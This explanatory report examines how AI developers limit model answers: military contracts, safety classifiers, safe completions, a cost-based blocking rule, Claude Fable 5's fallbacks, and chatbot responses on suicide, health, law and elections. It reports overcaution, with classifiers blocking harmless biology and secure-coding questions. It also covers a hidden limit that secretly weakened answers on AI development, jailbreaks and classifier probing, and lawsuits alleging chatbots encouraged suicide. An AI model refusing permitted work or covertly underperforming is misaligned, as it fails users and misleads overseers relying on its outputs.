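Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in February 2026. Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. According to press accounts, Google's contract states that its AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. The statement therefore seems more like a wish than an obligation.

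Google once had a stricter rule than any of these. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Maven, it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. Google could do this immediately and without anyone else's consent because the promises were company policy and no customer had a contractual right to them. A limit in a signed contract is at least harder for the supplier to abandon quietly.

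### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its US Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons.

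The projection of billions assumes that all the measures take effect, but Lin's injunction has blocked most of them since March. The government also pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Reuters nevertheless reports the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. No published figure separates out the damage from the remaining designation, but that damage could spread beyond the military. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

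The break between the government and Anthropic was never complete, perhaps because Anthropic's product was so strong. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

### What a limit achieves when the customer can switch

The Pentagon had another supplier within hours. If it wanted a language model for autonomous weapons, Anthropic's refusal would probably delay it at most by the months needed to replace Claude. Switching models would not fix the reliability problem, since a rival's model may make the same mistakes and its supplier may be less willing to mention them.

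The department also may not have wanted either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two prohibitions would have restricted the military very little unless the policy or the law later changed. Amodei's point about outdated surveillance law suggests that Anthropic was worried about uses that are already legal.

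The limits may have had more effect on other companies. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance wording during the uproar, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If all the leading suppliers kept the same two prohibitions, the military would have to use a weaker model, train its own or run an open-weight one. But each supplier gains business by being the first to give way, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling adds to the pressure to do so. An explicit agreement among competitors to keep the prohibitions could break competition law.

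A supplier that wants such a limit anyway can write it so that soldiers need not fear losing the model mid-operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. A better clause would list the exceptions in advance, such as automatic defence against incoming missiles, and forbid the supplier to alter or withdraw a deployed version. The supplier's only remedy for a breach would be to end the contract after, say, six months' notice.

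The supplier would still need a way to learn of a breach. An inspector with a security clearance could review a sample of the military's logs and tell the supplier only whether the military had kept to the terms, though the department might well refuse even that. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier that keeps the ability to build its limits into the next version could still be a supply chain risk, so the clauses least likely to provoke a designation are also the hardest for the supplier to enforce.

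## Limiting answers on biology, cyberattack and AI development

Military customers negotiate contracts, but most chatbot users just type a question, so a developer that wants to keep dangerous help from a few of them has to judge requests mostly by their text. It must decide which requests to restrict, how to respond to those, and how many harmless requests it is willing to block.

### Deciding what is in scope

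Developers usually classify requests as clearly harmful, dual-use or benign. In cybersecurity, asking for a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) is clearly harmful. Looking for flaws is dual-use because defenders do it too, and fixing an ordinary bug is benign.

Biology is harder to sort by topic. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A rule against growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have obstructed both. But if the rule made an exception for medicine, attackers would say they were making medicine, and Anthropic believes sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

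A request can also be dual-use without sounding alarming. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic tested how well its models could predict whether a genetic change would let the outer shell of a harmless virus assemble properly. Gene therapies use such viruses to carry genes into cells. The models did better than specialised protein software, although they had not been specifically trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

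Judging a user's intent from the wording of a request doesn't work very well. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tried two versions of one question on o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. Both asked for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

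OpenAI responded by revising its policy on wrongdoing to focus on the model's answer rather than the user's question. The model should not give replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. It may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but it may not coach someone through stealing a car. A user's stated intent still matters, but only as a reason to refuse. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to answer even a general question.

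### Refusing, answering in general terms or switching models

Refusing outright is the simplest way to handle a restricted request, but it is the least useful to someone with a good reason for asking. OpenAI's alternative is a safe completion, which helps as far as the policy allows but leaves out working detail. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company adopted this method because a choice between answering fully and refusing works poorly for dual-use subjects.

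The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Then it writes answers to many prompts, and an automated grader scores each one from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. With invented scores for the fireworks question, it works like this:

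| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full circuit values | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| No values, but pointers to safety standards and the manufacturer's data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General advice that lets a few working details slip | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The third reply is close to what GPT-5 wrote. The fourth shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, because a mild violation can score slightly higher than an answer with no violation if the grader is lenient about it.

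Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the smaller model, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about crime.

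The team also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled pair, the two versions were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among the unsafe answers, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Automated graders produced those figures, so OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's more helpful 30% of the time.

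The evidence therefore best supports the finding that safe completions make a model more helpful without making it noticeably less safe. The evidence that they stop dangerous people is weaker. The reviewers were not weapons specialists, and an expert may need only the general idea, a concern SecureBio's biologists had about GPT-5.5. Researchers have continued in this direction anyway. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that tries to make refusals more constructive without changing when the model refuses.

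Anthropic's Fable models use fallback, which sends blocked requests to a weaker model. The decision to block is still yes or no, but a user who is wrongly blocked gets the weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. An attacker gets that answer too, so fallback is safe only if the weaker model provides little uplift. Finding a suitable fallback model will probably get harder. Opus 5.5 already has the same expanded biology safeguards as the Fable models, and blocked biology requests still go to the older Opus 5. If each new model needs its own restrictions, the fallback model will stay the same while the most capable models improve.

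According to Anthropic, fallback is automatic in its apps, but developers who use its programming interface have to set it up themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a refusal with a reason code, and a program running unattended may stop.

### How developers build a classifier

To build a safety classifier, the developer's staff first write rules that describe what to block and what to allow. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution. The staff then use the rules to produce training data, which consists of thousands of example requests and answers, each labeled with the correct decision. A language model typically writes most of these examples. The classifier learns from them to score how likely any new text is to fall in the restricted area. The staff then test it on examples it hasn't seen, including disguised harmful requests, and choose the score above which it blocks text.

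Errors can enter at each step. Vague rules produce inconsistent examples. If the training data contains many examples of dangerous biology but few of ordinary homework, the classifier may learn to treat biology itself as a warning sign. Something like this may have happened with Fable 5. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test from June, found that it blocked all 15 school biology questions but only 11 of 15 virology questions.

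A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which a classifier blocks a request or by retraining the classifier. If a classifier blocks 6,000 of 10,000 harmless biology requests and 99 of 100 harmful ones, raising the score might cut the harmless blocks to 2,000 but let nine more harmful requests through. A retrained classifier that better distinguishes the two groups might also cut the harmless blocks to 2,000 while still blocking 99 harmful requests. A company that announces fewer false alarms should therefore also publish how many harmful requests its new classifier misses.

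### Where to place the boundary

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm if the system answers a harmful one, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering costs pH on average, and blocking costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

block when p > C/(H + C)

C might be $2 for a few minutes of a user's time. H is harder to estimate, but the invented outbreak used earlier to estimate harm avoided gives a figure. In that example, the restriction saved 400 lives a year over four attempts, or 100 lives per attempt. At $10 million per life, that is $1 billion per attempt. If an attacker needs 1,000 answers from the model, H is $1 million per answer. The threshold is then $2/$1,000,002, or about 1 in 500,000.

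In the household poison case, the restriction saved one life in 1,000 attempts, or $10,000 per attempt. If a poisoner needs ten answers, H is $1,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 500. The table applies both thresholds to the same four requests, using invented probabilities.

| Request | Chance that it is harmful | Decision if H is $1,000 | Decision if H is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protein? | 1 in 10 million | Answer | Answer |
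| How does this virus get into cells? | 1 in 100,000 | Answer | Block |
| How do I keep this virus alive for vaccine work? | 1 in 1,000 | Answer | Block |
| How do I make this virus spread more easily? | 1 in 20 | Block | Block |

In the second row, 99,999 people ask the question for innocent reasons for every one who means harm. Blocking them all wastes about $200,000 of their time but avoids $1 million of harm, so it is correct under the rule even though almost every block is a mistake. A very large H therefore produces a very wide safety margin. Here, the margin covers every request with at least a 1 in 500,000 chance of being harmful, which includes nearly everything a reasonable person would call innocent.

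The rule doesn't justify every false alarm, however. The day after Fable 5's launch, a writer typed "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards, and the block was an error under any sensible estimates.

The cost of a block, C, also varies a good deal between users. If a block costs a drug researcher $5,000 of work, the threshold rises to about 1 in 200, and the researcher should get answers that an anonymous user shouldn't. The main argument for exempting verified professionals is that one boundary can't suit both.

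Falling back to a weaker model changes both C and H. It might reduce C from $2 to 20 cents, since the user still gets a decent answer. That would lower the threshold to 1 in 5 million, so a developer with a good fallback model can justify an even wider margin. But H now covers only the extra harm that the stronger model's answer would do. If the weaker model would give an attacker the same help, H is zero and the block prevents no harm.

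Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 500,000 for a type of question, and a classifier's score is not a measured frequency. In practice, developers set the boundary by testing and judgement. The formula is still useful for checking an argument, because we can ask anyone who defends a block roughly what values of H and C would justify it.

A wide margin is also meant to protect against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier blocks a broad range of harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, a minor jailbreak will usually unlock only harmless requests. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier a much wider margin than any earlier model's.

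In June, a reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's temporary suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. The company's tests had shown that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so H was close to zero for those answers, and the rule alone would not have justified the extra false alarms.

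### Claude Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. From Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, most requests about biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic cited the threat from well-resourced attackers and its models' growing ability to do real scientific tasks.

The company reported that Fable 5's classifiers, taken together, triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That is an average across all users, so a biology teacher could still get a biology fallback in nearly every session, while a programmer might use the model for weeks without seeing one.

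Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. The new version, released in August, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or help them study, and doctors and nurses could use it for more clinical tasks. Requests in professional virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

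In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology fallbacks in general. But in September, when Fable 5.1 launched, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the drop for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. On either reading, a working virologist may have noticed hardly any difference. Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research, which is much vaguer than a percentage.

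Still, the update is decent evidence that much of the original block was unnecessary once the classifier improved. Because Anthropic chose to launch quickly, students and patients got a worse product for about two months, and researchers have waited longer. At launch Anthropic said it hoped to narrow the safeguards "as soon as possible", but it set no date or test for doing so, and it has since relied on special access programmes for professional research.

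### What Fable 5.2 blocks now

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the model released on 9 November keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. The company's help page describes the current arrangement for all three Fable models.

| Area | Requests that trigger a block | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | A large fraction of dual-use requests, such as virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design | Opus 5 answers |
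| Cybersecurity | Offensive techniques, such as building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 answers |
| AI development | A narrow set of tasks, such as infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and chip design | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Attempts to expose its summarised thinking | No answer from any model |

After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Even then, the classifier may trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that request before switching back.

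Security specialists were among the first to complain about Fable 5. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force team, wrote that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including requests to read a blog post. Security researcher Matt Suiche found that even asking for secure code set off the safeguards, according to SC Media. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

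Suiche's example is awkward for Anthropic because secure code makes attacks harder. If the safeguards push programmers towards a weaker model whenever they mention security, some software may end up with more flaws. C should include those flaws as well as the user's lost time.

Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission) still went to an Opus model, as did requests to search for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code isn't available.

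Anthropic also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, according to its system card. The company was therefore loosening the rules and adding caution at the same time, which is consistent with the decision rule because a more capable model raises H for the requests that remain in scope. Users therefore can't count on false alarms falling steadily with each release. Anthropic still warns people who do routine security work with a Fable model to expect high fallback rates.

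### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to "frontier LLM development", the building of the most capable language models, including preparing a model's initial training and designing specialised chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the least scrupulous developers to ignore them.

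For biology and cybersecurity, the user saw a notice and got an answer from another model. For AI development, Fable 5 itself would answer, but less well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text of the system card, which lists three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model, adjust the model's internal calculations while it ran, or attach a small set of extra parameters trained to change its behaviour. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

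The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Late on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible.

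Anthropic gave a technical reason for hiding the limit, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If a notice appears whenever the classifier triggers, an attacker can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. A classifier that withstands repeated rewording takes time to build and tends to block more harmless requests. A hidden limit doesn't show the attacker which requests trigger it, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner.

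This advantage was real but probably smaller than it looked. The system card had disclosed the limit, so a rival laboratory could check for it by sending the same task to Fable 5 and an older model and comparing the results, or by running the code and timing it. The well-funded competitors that worried Anthropic could afford such checks more easily than a university group.

The main objection is that a hidden limit makes every answer less trustworthy. At 0.03%, about 300 requests in a million would get a weakened answer. A researcher who got a poor answer would nearly always be seeing an ordinary mistake, but couldn't be sure. A false alarm also does more harm when the limit is hidden. A wrongly blocked user loses a few minutes and tries something else, whereas a user given a deliberately weakened answer might spend a week training a model with it before noticing the problem. Under the decision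 rule, this larger C requires a much higher threshold.

Critics also worried that test scores would be misleading, according to Understanding AI. Academics test new models on tasks that include AI research. If the model secretly performs worse on those tasks, its published scores will be too low, and people who rely on them will underestimate how dangerous the model is.

Some of the anger was about the restriction itself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* suggests that withholding the newest abilities from AI research would probably have caused an uproar even without the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the limit would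 hold back people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Making the limit visible did not address these objections, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely.

Anthropic kept the limit but made it visible to users. Flagged requests at first fell back to Opus 4.8 and now fall back to Opus 5. The company had hidden the limit hoping to avoid more false alarms, and it warned that users might now see more of them while it refined the classifier.

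Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging customers for requests that its classifiers for biology, AI development or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) block before any output appears. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms are rarest in these three categories. The charges add up for an attacker who sends thousands of reworded requests. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked pays only a small amount, but gets no answer from the model they chose.

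## Limiting answers on self-harm, health, law and politics

Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus may be planning to harm strangers, but someone who asks about suicide, stopping a medicine or ignoring an eviction notice is usually the person at risk. A refusal may leave them with nobody else to ask. Wrongly blocking these questions can therefore do as much harm as the block is meant to prevent, whereas in the decision rule for biology questions, a wrongly blocked user lost a few minutes.

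### How many users raise suicide, and what the lawsuits allege

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that more than a million people discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, so 0.15% would now be about 1.5 million people. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can change the estimate a lot.

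Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of court records, reports that a federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, and was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output is speech. If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, a law limiting its answers would be much harder to defend under the US Constitution. The company settled with Garcia and other families before any court decided the question, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. As of 25 October, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

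Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it, giving dangerous medical advice, and flattering users and imitating human emotion to keep them talking. A filter that refuses individual questions would do little about the flattery and imitated emotion, which develop over weeks of friendly conversation.

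### What the companies changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The model might give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, answer something it should have refused. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and retrained its default model in October with help from more than 170 clinicians. In an automated evaluation on over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's replies followed company policy, up from 77%. The clinicians who rated replies on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some would object to certain replies even if the model scored 100%.

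Character.AI took a blunter approach and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In the company's tests, the notes increased the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates, so the figure could reflect a rise from 10% to 14% or from 60% to 83%.

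### Scoring replies by level of risk

The most detailed comparison is *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, by Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026). In March 2026, they asked five chatbots 30 questions, each 100 times through the companies' own apps and 100 times through the programming interfaces (APIs) that other developers use to build products. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. They rated questions about national statistics lowest and questions about making a suicide attempt more lethal highest.

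| Risk of a direct answer | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 99% |
| Low | Almost 100% | 98% |
| Medium | 87% | 71% |
| High | 80% | 48% |
| Very high | 25% | 5% |

The figures in both columns fall as the risk rises, as a designer would want, but those in the API column fall only at a much higher level of risk. A homework helper or video game character that uses one of these models through the API may therefore give answers that the model's own app would withhold, unless its developer adds safeguards.

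Fewer direct answers are not always better. A chatbot should answer when a user reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, but the Grok app gave a direct answer in none of 100 tries, while Grok's API gave one every time. Some of the app's replies may still have pointed to a helpline, because the researchers classed a bare referral as indirect. A score that rewards every refusal would rank the app's behavior as the safest of the five.

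The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots were adequate at assessing very low or very high suicide risk but unreliable in between. In one of the studies it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran described to it, regardless of how severe the case was.

### Refusing, referring, talking or alerting someone

Refusal is the right response to a request for a method of self-harm, but it fits badly when someone is only describing how they feel. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models several thousand social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Most of the models hardly ever refused, but one small model, Phi-4-mini, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the time. The team looked inside the models and found signs that these refusals came from the same internal pattern as refusals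 of harmful requests, so a model may treat an expression of distress as a request for something dangerous.

Suppressing that pattern made the models engage more but didn't reliably make their replies safer. The models could still overlook the distress or agree with a harmful belief. Instructions written by clinicians worked better. They sorted disclosures into three levels of concern and told the model how to acknowledge the person, when to ask about immediate safety and when to bring in crisis services. These instructions lowered both refusals and the share of risky replies. An automated judge scored the replies. Each test covered only one reply to one post, so the result may not hold over a long conversation.

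Almost every chatbot now offers a helpline. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, which the simulated user then declined up to ten times. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

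Persistence alone isn't a good measure either. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but almost never asked whether the user was safe after the subject changed. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help, but rarely mentioned anyone else who could help. Suicide prevention courses teach laypeople to find out what is stopping the person from getting help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about this. The chatbots that dropped the referral soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's support, which is the dependence alleged in the lawsuits.

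Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name someone for ChatGPT to notify, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If an automated system detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then aim to review the case in under an hour, and can send the contact a short message that leaves out the conversation. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

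An alert is the only one of these responses that can reach someone who would never call a helpline. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. But alerts work only for people who set them up beforehand. NPR found that ChatGPT did not mention the feature to a new user, and OpenAI would not say how many people had enrolled. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which makes it harder for them to choose a contact.

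Parents whose ChatGPT accounts are linked to a teenager's get alerts without the teenager approving each one, but these alerts have performed poorly in outside tests. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts without triggering an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI disputes the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). More sensitive alerts would lead some teenagers to stop confiding in the chatbot, and a few teenagers have parents who would make things worse.

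### What happened to the users

Nearly all of this evidence is about the text of replies, so it doesn't show whether fewer people attempted suicide. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details after searching online about suicide go on to call. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes towards seeking it but, on average, haven't made them more likely to do so.

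The evidence in favour of talking is just as weak. The 2026 review of risk assessment cites a survey in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Nobody knows how many would have recovered anyway, and the survey could not include users who had died. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes research on human oversight of mental health chatbots as limited.

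On this evidence, designers have good reason to make models withhold details of self-harm methods in every product, including those built on APIs. Otherwise, it seems better for a model to keep talking under rules that clinicians wrote than to end the conversation, provided the rules keep directing the user back to other people. But *Please Reach Out* (2026) points out that researchers and clinicians have not agreed on a standard for how a model should behave, and a legislature that set one now would mostly be guessing.

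### Laws on therapy and professional advice

Several US states have legislated anyway. The table covers three laws and one bill.

| Measure | Who must comply | What it forbids or requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy to the public, and licensed therapists | Bans offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; therapists may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions alone | Up to $10,000 per violation |
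| California, SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Requires a published protocol on suicidal content, including crisis referrals, and extra protections for known minors | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
| California, AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Bans wording that implies a licensed health professional is giving the advice | Action by the health licensing boards, with each use a separate violation |
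| New York, S7263, a bill introduced in 2025 | Companies that run chatbots | Would ban substantive advice that only a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, may give | Users could sue for their losses, and a disclaimer would be no defence |

None of the three laws had led to a publicly reported fine or judgment by early 2026, but the Illinois act still had an effect. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that a therapy app called Ash had blocked users in Illinois. In a message to those users, its makers blamed what they called misguided legislation. They also complained that general-purpose chatbots remained available. The complaint has merit, since the act applies most clearly to products that call themselves therapy, and people in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT when they are lonely.

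SB 243 fits the evidence better than a ban on these conversations would, because it regulates how a chatbot handles a crisis. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify what the chatbot should do after a user declines a referral to crisis services. All 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested gave a referral, but they behaved very differently afterwards.

AB 489 targets deception and doesn't restrict the advice itself. The New York bill is much broader. Under it, a chatbot could probably still explain what a blood test measures, but a company worried about lawsuits might well stop it from telling users what their own results mean.

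### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Wrong medical advice can kill. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360 reported in July that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. No court has ruled on either claim.

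The harm done when a chatbot refuses to help is harder to see than the harm done by a bad answer, because people who are refused don't sue. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Therapy is also scarce, and a chatbot can help some people who are waiting for it. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, users with depression reported an average drop in symptoms of 51%, clearly more than a waiting-list group did. Staff monitored the conversations, so the result may not apply to an unsupervised app. Under the Illinois act, nobody could offer such a chatbot to the public as therapy unless a licensed professional conducted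 the sessions.

How these losses compare depends on what the user would do otherwise. Suppose 1,000 tenants receive eviction notices and a chatbot gives 950 of them the correct deadline. With invented numbers:

| If the chatbot refuses | Tenants who miss the deadline | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| They have no other help | 300 | 250 more miss it |
| They all call a lawyer | 10 | 40 fewer miss it |

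A model's refusal to give legal advice protects tenants who can afford a lawyer but harms those who can't. A ban on models giving professional advice therefore appeals most to people who would lose least from it. The professions it protects from competition also have an interest in supporting it, which is a reason to ask for evidence for their warnings, even though those warnings may be true.

Restrictions on medical answers should distinguish between kinds of request rather than allow or forbid the whole subject. A chatbot can explain a diagnosis or help a patient prepare for an appointment with little risk. Helping someone stop an essential medicine without a doctor is far more dangerous, and the user often can't recognise a wrong answer until it is too late. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy has forbidden tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement.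 The company said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, so users can learn very little from the policy about what the model will answer.

### Election questions

Companies had a fairly strong reason to limit answers about voting in 2024. Early that year the AI Democracy Projects, a group of journalists and researchers, asked election officials and other experts to rate five leading models' answers to voters' questions, and they judged about half inaccurate. A voter who is given the wrong polling date can miss the election, and the mistake can't be corrected afterwards.

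Google had its Gemini chatbot decline questions about elections and suggest a web search. OpenAI let ChatGPT answer many political questions, but when Americans asked how to vote, the chatbot directed them to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. OpenAI counted about a million such replies in the month before the November 2024 election.

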